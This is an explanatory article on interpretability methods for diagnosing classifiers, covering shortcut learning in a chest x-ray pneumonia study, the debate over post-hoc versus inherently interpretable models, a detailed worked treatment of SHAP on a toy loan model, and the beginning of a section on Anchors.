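# Post-hoc and built-in explanations for diagnosing classifiers: SHAP, Anchors and DiCE compared with prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

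## What an explanation must do to help diagnose a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A bank can use one to sort loan applications into approvals and refusals, and a hospital can use one to find chest x-rays that show signs of pneumonia. A training procedure adjusts a modern classifier's internal values until its outputs match the labels on a large set of past examples, and the result is usually a black box. The neural network in the pneumonia study discussed below has almost seven million of these values, and a person could read them all without learning why it flagged a particular patient.

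Explanations can be post-hoc or built into the model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a trained model, which leaves the model unchanged. SHAP gives each input feature a score, Anchors finds an if-then rule that fits the prediction, and DiCE finds altered inputs that would receive a different prediction. An inherently interpretable model is designed so that the parts shown to the user as the explanation also compute the prediction. Prototype networks classify an image by its resemblance to stored examples. Concept bottleneck models first predict properties that people have names for, such as a bone spur, and then predict the label from those properties.

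### Right for the wrong reason

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest x-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On images from Indiana, which were not used in training, the AUC fell to 0.815. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone, without using the x-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

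Hospital identity is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps of its activity highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Because the heatmaps come from this second network, they do not show that the pneumonia network relied on the token. Even the second network did not need it, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

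Networks have changed since 2018, but *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that modern pretrained image encoders do not solve the problem, and gives the much-cited example of models that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the practical danger that arises because screening models often go from a large referral centre to district hospitals and mobile units, where the scanners stamp a different code on the image, or none. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) points out that high scores alone do not reveal whether a model has learned clinically relevant features.

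Diagnosing a classifier means finding out whether it is right for the right reason. A test at an outside hospital can show that something is wrong but not what, so an explanation should identify the problem.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. SHAP, Anchors and DiCE are mainly local methods. A developer checking whether a classifier relies on a shortcut wants a global conclusion, such as "this model uses the hospital's identity", and must either infer it from many local explanations or inspect a model whose prototypes or concepts can all be viewed at once.

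Either kind of explanation can be convincing and wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually determines the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. A heatmap that highlights the lungs can convince a radiologist even if the network was using the corner of the image. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful reason, and takes that reason to be the model's. They think this may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one, and that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter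 of degree.

Intervening on a model might show whether an explanation is faithful when inspection cannot. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, reduces faithfulness to two conditions that can be checked. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the output changes when someone alters the input or an internal variable. For example, if an explanation implies that blanking out the corner of an x-ray should lower the pneumonia score by 0.3, one can blank out the corner, run the model again and compare the actual change with the predicted one. The second, validity, requires the alteration to be of a kind that appeared in the training data. A network trained on x-rays without black squares may react to the square itself, and the test would then measure that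 reaction instead of the corner's usual role. The paper is about language models, but both conditions apply to classifiers without much change.

### Repair and recourse

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. An explanation is actionable if it lets someone take a useful step. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) sets a fairly demanding standard: the insight should lead to a decision that people would not have made otherwise, and ideally someone should have tested whether the decision helps. The paper also stresses that audiences have different needs. A developer can change the training data, a clinician can check the reasoning against medical knowledge or override an output, and an auditor wants a summary of the whole system.

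For diagnosis, two kinds of step matter most. Repair is a change to the model or its training data that removes a fault. The pneumonia study contains a small example. Zech and colleagues drew training groups that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. With 5% at each, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. So a developer who learns that hospital identity drives the predictions has something definite to do, namely balance the data, even though the in-house score will then look worse. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the outside figures are rough.)

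Recourse is a change that an affected person can make to obtain a different decision, such as raising their income to get a loan. It needs a different kind of explanation from diagnosis. A list of changes that would have won one applicant a loan may teach a developer nothing about a hidden shortcut, and a rejected applicant gains little from hearing that the training data were unbalanced. Recourse hardly makes sense for some classifiers, such as those that detect pneumonia, because a patient does not want to know how to alter an x-ray to lower its score.

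### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) is the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models from the start. She means models with a constrained form, such as a short list of rules or a points system, where the right constraint depends on the field.

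Her central argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong on some inputs as long as people still need the black box. If the explanation matched it on every input, it would do the same job in a form that people can read, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

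Matching a classifier's outputs is not enough to explain it, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an approximation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions. The resulting explanation for a prediction could be "because they are black", even though the original model never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted its own model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

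Rudin also proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule applies only if such a model exists, and she holds that one usually does when the data consist of meaningful features.

Rudin's central argument is strongest against explanations that try to stand in for the entire model, and it proves less about narrower statements. "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" is a counterfactual, an altered input close to the original that receives a different prediction. Anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the debt figure and running the model again. If the decision flips, the statement is exactly true of the model, even though it is far from a replacement for the model. Rudin has shown only that explanations of this kind are incomplete. She separately objects that explanations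 can leave out so much that they make no sense, and that the smallest sufficient change may differ from one person to another.

Her treatment of the x-ray case is also less one-sided than the title suggests. She writes that the hospital confounding would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". That may be optimistic for both kinds of model, since Zech and colleagues discovered some of the telltale markings only by looking through the images by hand.

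### The defence

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argue that they can still be useful to doctors. Scientists learn a good deal from idealised models that are literally false, and an approximate explanation can likewise give a clinician functional understanding, a sense of how the output would change if the patient's data were different. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to predict such changes.

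They also report that, in a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system and its heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those working with the black box alone. The experts with explanations were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Explanations can also help a clinician justify a decision when accompanied by information about how the developers built the system and where it is known to fail. They question why software should meet a higher standard than doctors, whose own explanations often do not match how they reached a judgement, even though patients and colleagues rely on them. They do not claim that post-hoc explanation solves the black-box problem, which they regard as several problems that need several remedies, including training for clinicians and monitoring after deployment.

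Much of this is persuasive as a defence of using explanations at the bedside, but less so as a defence of using them to diagnose a classifier. Hatherley and colleagues grant that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, which is what the developer of the pneumonia network needed to know. Better team performance also does not show that explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever it is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly do better with it, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its decision.

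The comparison with human experts has a similar problem. People may well accept a colleague's tidied-up reasons, but a developer looking for a shortcut in a classifier cannot, because the tidying would hide it. The defenders give a good example of the harm in a footnote. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own position. The budget may be a perfectly good justification, but finding the money will not change his mind. Likewise, an applicant who acts on an unfaithful explanation of a loan refusal may fix the stated problem and still be refused.

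### What each side has to show

A post-hoc explanation can be faithful to a model and still tell us almost nothing about it, so faithfulness is not enough. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) makes this precise. It starts with the set of all functions that the model might be, given what we already know. The model's prediction for one input rules out the functions that disagree on that input, and the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set than before, where complexity is roughly how well functions from the set can fit random labels.

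The paper then proves that popular methods fail this test when the model is unrestricted. SHAP and Anchors are uninformative about decision trees of unrestricted size, and counterfactuals are uninformative about differentiable functions, which include many neural networks. The methods become informative if the tree is known to be shallow, or if the output is known to change no faster than a given rate. An explanation can also be informative if it provably holds across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. The theorems concern a single explanation at a single point, which is much closer to the situation of an applicant with one letter from the bank than to that of a developer who can query the model thousands of times.

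Jacovi and Goldberg insist that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must pass the same tests as any post-hoc method. Many researchers once took attention weights, the numbers some language networks use to combine information from different words, as a built-in record of which words mattered. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain that this reading is unreliable because the weights apply to internal representations, and an earlier, unconstrained part of the network may already have mixed the words together. They note that prototype networks are also only partly constrained.

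An explanation must also name its variables correctly. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, distinguish causal faithfulness, where the explanation correctly predicts what a variable does to the output, from semantic faithfulness, where the variable's human label correctly describes what it contains. An explanation can be causally faithful but not semantically faithful if it uses a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Researchers call this leakage. They also state that inherent interpretability is a guarantee about particular questions, not a guarantee that a person can understand the whole model.

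### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose we know exactly how a bank's classifier works. It uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a high income, a clean credit record, and collateral (property the bank could take if the loan went unpaid). Each is true for half of all applicants, and the three are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. The model approves applicants who have a high income and at least one of the other two.

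| High income | Clean record | Collateral | Share of applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/8 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1/8 | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1/8 | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | 1/8 | Refuse |
| No | Either | Either | 1/2 | Refuse |

The applicant in the fourth row has a high income but no clean record or collateral, and the model refuses her.

Among real applicants, income and collateral tend to go together. The rule is short enough to understand without a separate explanation, so we can use it to check what SHAP, Anchors and DiCE report. The applicant, however, sees only the refusal. Three yes/no features allow 256 possible decision rules, and 128 of them would refuse her, so the refusal alone can't tell her which of those was used. A method that misleads her about a rule this simple has failed on an easy case. Success would prove less, since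 Günther and colleagues would expect post-hoc explanations to work on simple rules.

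## How SHAP divides a prediction among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. The scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee adapted the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players.

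### Shapley's formula

In such a game any group of players, or coalition, can play without the others, and a function v gives the amount v(S) that each coalition S would win. What a player adds usually depends on who is already playing. Shapley's solution is to let the players join one at a time, credit each with the change in winnings when they join, and average over every possible order. With M players, player i receives

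φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The Shapley value is the only payment rule that satisfies four axioms. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists them as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Efficiency means that the payments add up to the total winnings. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payment. The dummy axiom means that a player who never adds anything receives nothing. Linearity means that if one game's winnings are the sum of two other games' winnings, each player's payment in that game is the sum of their payments in the other two.

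Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions, which includes consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score must not fall. Older importance measures for decision trees lack this property. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a disease score that depends on fever and cough. Adding 10 points to the disease score whenever the patient has a cough lowers cough's importance under several standard measures.

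To treat a trained model as a game and apply Shapley's formula, we need a rule for the model's output when only some features are known. This rule is called the value function. It is needed because the model only runs on complete inputs. The loan model from the previous section, for example, needs all three features before it can approve or refuse anyone. SHAP's value function holds the known features at the applicant's values, varies the others, and takes the mean output.

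### The refused applicant's scores

Of the three features, the refused applicant has only the high income. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The eight expected outputs are easy to calculate because the features are independent and evenly split.

| What is known about her | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 |
| High income | 0.75 |
| No clean record | 0.25 |
| No collateral | 0.25 |
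| High income, no clean record | 0.5 |
| High income, no collateral | 0.5 |
| No clean record, no collateral | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

Three features can be added in six orders. Income comes first in two of them and raises the expected output by 0.375, from 0.375 to 0.75. It comes second in two more and raises the output by 0.25. It comes last in the remaining two and changes nothing, because an applicant with neither a clean record nor collateral is certain to be refused. Income's score is the average over the six orders, (2 × 0.375 + 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0) / 6, or +0.208.

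The same procedure gives −0.292 for both the record and collateral. The three scores are exactly 5/24, −7/24 and −7/24. They sum to −0.375, which is her result of 0 minus the average output of 0.375.

### A postcode that the model does not use

Real features are rarely independent. Suppose the bank also stores a yes/no postcode feature that matches the credit record exactly, because everyone with a clean record lives in one set of postcodes and everyone else in another. The model does not use the postcode, but SHAP may still give it a nonzero score, depending on how the value function fills in the unknown features.

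A marginal value function, also called interventional, draws the unknown features from the whole population, whatever the known features are. A conditional value function draws them only from people who share the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the features are independent. For the refused applicant they give these scores:

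| Feature | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| High income | +0.208 | +0.177 |
| No clean record | −0.292 | −0.115 |
| No collateral | −0.292 | −0.323 |
| Postcode | 0 | −0.115 |

With the marginal function, learning her postcode never changes the expected output, because the model does not use it. With the conditional function, her postcode implies that she has no clean record, so learning it lowers the expected output as much as learning the record itself would. Whichever of the two features is added first accounts for the whole drop and the other adds nothing, so averaging gives them equal scores.

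Both columns satisfy Shapley's axioms, including the dummy axiom, which gives nothing to a player who adds nothing. The postcode does add something in the conditional game, so giving it credit there doesn't violate the axiom. The axioms apply within a given game and can't be used to choose between games.

Marginal scores suit questions about which inputs the model's calculation responds to, and conditional scores suit questions about what a feature reveals about the likely output. A developer looking for a shortcut usually needs marginal scores. For example, a second model that used the postcode in place of the record would make the same decision as the first about every real applicant, and its conditional scores would be identical. Its marginal scores, however, would assign the −0.292 to the postcode instead of the record. Conditional scores can also give race a score in a model that never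 used it, which is the error that worried Rudin.

Computing marginal scores, though, requires running the model on combinations of features that no real person has, such as a clean record in a postcode where nobody has one. This does no harm when the model ignores postcodes, but with a neural network it can violate Madsen and colleagues' validity condition.

Lundberg and Lee's paper contains both versions. It defines SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumes that features are independent to make those expectations easier to estimate, which amounts to using the marginal function. Researchers have since proposed many more versions, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a human-centred audit of Shapley variants, sorts them by how they represent an absent feature. Readers therefore need to know which value function was used to interpret a feature's SHAP value.

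Correlation also makes scores unstable when a developer retrains the model. The record model and the postcode model are equally accurate, and a different random start could produce one instead of the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model would then have to change, so it could not be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many trained models. Correlated features then get similar scores, but the ranking no longer separates them, so it doesn't help someone find out whether one particular model depends on postcodes.

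### KernelSHAP

Three features form eight coalitions, but 30 form more than a billion, and each coalition requires an average over many model runs. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues note in *Verified SHAP* (2026) that exact computation for neural networks is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as even harder than NP-hard. Most SHAP scores for neural networks are therefore estimates.

KernelSHAP, the estimator from the 2017 paper, works with any model. It treats the scores as the coefficients of a linear regression. The regression looks for an additive function, g(S) = φ₀ plus the scores of the features in S, that matches the expected output v(S) as closely as possible across coalitions. Its squared errors have the weights

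(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weights are infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to match those two exactly. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With 15 features, a coalition of one has a weight of about 0.067 and a coalition of seven has about 0.00004. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every coalition included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

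In the loan example, six coalitions remain after setting aside the empty and the full one. With three features they all have equal weight, and each gives a target for one score. Knowing only her income gives an expected output of 0.75, so income's score should be 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. Knowing only her record and collateral gives the same output as knowing everything, so income's score should be 0. The two targets for the record are −0.125 and −0.5, and those for collateral are the same. Averaging each pair gives 0.1875 for income and −0.3125 each for the record and collateral, which sum to −0.4375. The scores have to sum to −0.375, so the regression adds a third of the 0.0625 difference to each. The final scores are +0.208 for income and −0.292 each for the record and collateral, as before.

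A full regression takes on the order of 2^M + M³ steps for M features, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of the coalitions. Much recent work tries to improve this sampling. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which has accuracy guarantees and needs a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Fumagalli and colleagues explained why it helps to sample each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. They proved that Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two coalitions' values, so pairing them cancels out information that would otherwise act as noise. Their estimator, OddSHAP, builds on this result. On a health dataset with 79 features and a budget of 5,864 evaluations, its mean squared error was about a tenth of Leverage SHAP's and a sixtieth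 of the error from sampling random orders.

Until recently, researchers could check such estimates only on very small neural networks, because they couldn't compute the exact values for larger ones. Boetius and colleagues made it possible to check somewhat larger networks with an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the exact values. It splits the coalitions into those that contain a chosen feature and those that do not, bounds the explained feature's contribution in each group, and keeps splitting until the bounds are tight enough. The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case.

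All of this brings the estimates closer to the Shapley values, but it doesn't show that those values describe the model well.

### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data are sums of decision trees, and their structure allows a much faster method. A tree tests one feature at a time and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds an output. If a feature is unknown, one can follow both branches and average their outputs, weighted by the share of training examples that went each way. The slow approach repeats this for every coalition.

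TreeSHAP goes through each tree once, tracking the proportion of coalitions that would reach each branch. It tracks each coalition size separately because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. For M features and T trees, each with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, this reduces the running time from the order of T × L × 2^M to T × L × D². In 2018, Lundberg, Erion and Lee could explain a prediction in 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10.

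TreeSHAP saves the most time when explaining a whole dataset. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for basic explanations of their kidney disease data, and more than three years for the interactions between pairs of features. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, made the method faster by replacing the tallies with a sum over eight fixed points. On 12 benchmarks, their version ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. They have merged it into XGBoost, a popular library for tree models.

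TreeSHAP's scores are exact, but only for its own value function. The default, path-dependent version fills in missing features from the training counts stored in the tree, which only roughly approximates a conditional expectation. It would give the postcode a score of 0, for instance, because the tree never splits on it. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that under this version, two trees that compute the same function can receive different explanations. Background SHAP instead takes missing values from a reference dataset, as a marginal value function does. It used to be much slower, but *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a method from 2023 whose running time grows with the sum of the numbers of explained and reference examples, rather than with their product as before. For a shortcut search, the background version seems safer, since its scores depend on what the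 trees compute and not on how they are arranged.

### Non-zero scores for irrelevant features

SHAP gives the refused applicant's income a score of +0.208. But no change to her income would have altered the decision, because she has neither a clean record nor collateral, and the classifier refuses every such applicant regardless of income.

To logicians, an abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The only one for this refusal is "no clean record and no collateral". A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, so her income is irrelevant to the refusal.

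*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) surveys such cases reported since 2023. In one of the simplest, a model has two yes/no features. If feature 1 is true, the output is 1, whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is false, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is true and −0.5 when it is false. Both features are true in the input being explained, so the output is 1, and feature 1 alone guarantees it.

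SHAP gives the opposite impression. The average output is 0.75. Feature 1 raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, when it joins first, and lowers it by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1, when it joins second. These contributions average to 0, so feature 2 receives the whole 0.25 difference between the output and the average, although it does not affect the output when feature 1 is true. The survey gives further examples with continuous inputs and with outputs that change smoothly, so the problem is not limited to small tables.

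Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading. That seems a little harsh for the applicant's income, because learning that her income is high doubles her expected chance of approval from 0.375 to 0.75. The score misleads only someone who reads it as a claim about what could change her result. The score of zero is harder to defend, because people do treat a score near zero as evidence that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a 2021 study of cancer trials that drew this conclusion about the rules for admitting patients. A developer who ignored low-scoring features would miss the only feature that matters in the two-feature model.

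To fix this, the survey keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. A coalition has value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature model the corrected scores are 1 and 0, and for the refused applicant they are 0 for income, 0.5 for the record and 0.5 for collateral. The corrected scores also work for categories with no numerical order, but they are never negative, so they cannot show the direction of a feature's effect on the output.

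The guarantee is also difficult to check. For a complex model, nuSHAP, the tool that computes the corrected scores, tests only a sample of inputs, so a "guaranteed" prediction may fail on an input outside the sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's five top-ranked features with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digits, using an overlap scale from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, which is fair for the digits, where the mean overlap was 0, but not for the small iris flower dataset, where it was 0.84.

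### The impossibility theorem

A more general objection concerns what anyone can infer from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) considered a user who sees one feature's score for one input and wants to know how the model behaves on similar inputs. For example, the user might want to know whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower her chance of a loan, or whether the model reacts at all to the pixels of a watermark on an x-ray.

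Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output, which is Shapley's efficiency axiom. Linear here means that if the model merely adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP with a marginal value function satisfies both. The theorem also needs two conditions on the setting:

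- The feature varies continuously around the input, and the baseline data include some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The set of models under consideration is rich enough to contain any function that has the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no test based on the score is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a test detects a behaviour at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, it also raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some models without it. The test may therefore do no better than answering "yes" at random 90% of the time.

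The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then requires the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline data. Changing f far from x can move that average up or down without altering f near x, so any score is possible. A score of +1, for example, is compatible with f rising, falling or staying flat near x. This argument requires baseline data far from x and models flexible enough to bend there, which is why the theorem needs both conditions.

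A worst-case theorem may not tell us much about ordinary models, so the paper also examines those. For one family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the curve's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. The researchers then trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used the scores to judge whether a feature should go up or down and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Some simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the input), did much better on several of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

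These networks date from 2022 and are small, but the argument does not depend on their age. It covers only conclusions drawn from the score at one input, with no other knowledge of the model, and it does not apply to simple models. For a linear model, SHAP recovers the behaviour correctly. The loan rule is another exception. Of the 128 rules that would refuse the applicant, only the bank's actual rule gives income a score as high as 5/24. If she knew that exact score and that the three features were independent and evenly split, she could work out the whole rule. This agrees with Günther and colleagues' result that explanations can be informative when the possible models are simple enough.

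Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change with its input. That is a lot of runs for one question, but a developer with access to the model can often do them. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

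### Agreement between methods

SHAP is one of many feature attribution methods, and they often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Part of the disagreement is expected, because methods that compare the input with different baselines, or treat absent features differently, measure different things. The marginal and conditional columns for the loan applicant show that SHAP values can differ in the same way. A practitioner who runs three methods and keeps the most convincing result is choosing an explanation for its plausibility.

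Agreement among several methods does not guarantee that a result is reliable. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranked the features in broadly similar ways, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The researchers then changed the features one at a time and measured how far the language model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful" shifted. SHAP's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the shift and no reliable correlation with its direction.

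The experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because the scores were explanations of the small classifier, while the interventions measured the language model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier need not predict how the language model behaves. But the three methods still agreed with one another, so their agreement clearly could not replace the intervention.

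The original evidence for SHAP was weaker still. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in simple stories, such as one about three men who share a prize, and found that their answers matched SHAP better than the competing methods. This shows that people find Shapley's division natural, which supports what Jacovi and Goldberg call the plausibility of SHAP's scores. It does not establish their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect the model's reasoning.

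### What a score permits

A developer can use SHAP to decide where to look. If a pneumonia classifier's marginal scores are often high in the corner of the image, it is worth covering the corner and running the model again, which gives a more direct answer than the scores. A low score is weaker evidence, because opposite effects can cancel. A developer can also deliberately build a biased model whose SHAP scores conceal the bias, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) warns that explanations in general can be manipulated. An auditor therefore has even less reason than a developer to take a clean set of scores as proof that the model is unbiased.

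A developer can't tell from a SHAP score alone how to fix a classifier, even when the score is correct. If the score shows that the corner of the image matters, the developer still has to find out why, and then choose between cropping the images, rebalancing the data across hospitals and collecting new data.

The scores do not show the refused applicant what she would need to change, either. Suppose a second bank approves only people who have a high income, a clean record and collateral. It would refuse her too, with scores of +0.042 for income, −0.083 for the record and −0.083 for collateral. On a bar chart, the two banks' explanations have the same shape, with one bar pointing up and two equal bars pointing down, even though either a clean record or collateral would get her the loan at the first bank and she needs both at the second. The corrected scores do not help her either, since they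 are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 at both banks.

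## How Anchors finds if-then rules

Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has no clean record and no collateral, the model refuses". The rule is true of the input being explained, and the model almost always makes the same prediction for other inputs that fit it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018) to fix a weakness of their earlier method, LIME, which approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum of the features. For a film review that contained the words "not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would predict the model's output wrongly, because LIME's explanation doesn't show which inputs the weight applies to. The anchor for the first review requires both "not" and "bad", so it clearly doesn't apply to the second.

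### Precision and coverage

Anchors needs a population of altered versions of the input. A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs fitting the rule that get the same prediction as the original. For a model f, an input x and a rule A,

prec(A) = P[ f(z) = f(x) | z fits A ]

where z is an altered input drawn at random. The rule's coverage is the share of the whole population that fits it. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95, and the best anchor is the one with the greatest coverage.

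Nobody can compute the exact precision for an arbitrary black box, so Anchors estimates it from samples and requires that

P[ prec(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ

with δ set at 0.05. The threshold lets 5% of the inputs that fit the rule be exceptions. The δ separately allows a 5% chance that lucky sampling made a bad rule look good. For a rule with no exceptions, a simple statistical test would need 59 matching predictions in a row to reach that confidence. For a rule whose true precision is 0.96, it would need roughly a thousand samples, because 0.96 is so close to the threshold.

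### The search

The search starts from the empty rule, which has no conditions and fits every input. It adds one condition at a time, each true of the original input, so the first round has one candidate rule per feature. To test a candidate, the program draws altered versions of the original input that fit the rule and runs the model on them.

Anchors alters inputs differently depending on the type of data. In a table, it keeps the values that the rule mentions and takes the rest of the row from the dataset. In a text, it keeps the rule's words and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. In an image, it divides the picture into segments, keeps those in the rule and pastes another picture over the rest.

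Running the model takes most of the time, so Anchors avoids sampling every candidate rule equally. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines. Each rule is a machine, and a sample counts as a win when the prediction stays the same. An algorithm called KL-LUCB estimates each rule's precision, with upper and lower confidence bounds. At each step it samples from the rule with the highest estimate and from its strongest rival, the other rule with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than a small tolerance (0.1 in the paper) above the leader's lower bound.

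Anchors uses beam search, which keeps the ten best candidate rules in each round and extends all of them. If it kept only the best one, it could not recover from a poor early choice, and it would stop at the first rule to pass even if another had greater coverage. Once a rule has passed, the search drops every candidate with less coverage, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the passing rule with the greatest coverage, though there may be a rule with even greater coverage that it never tried.

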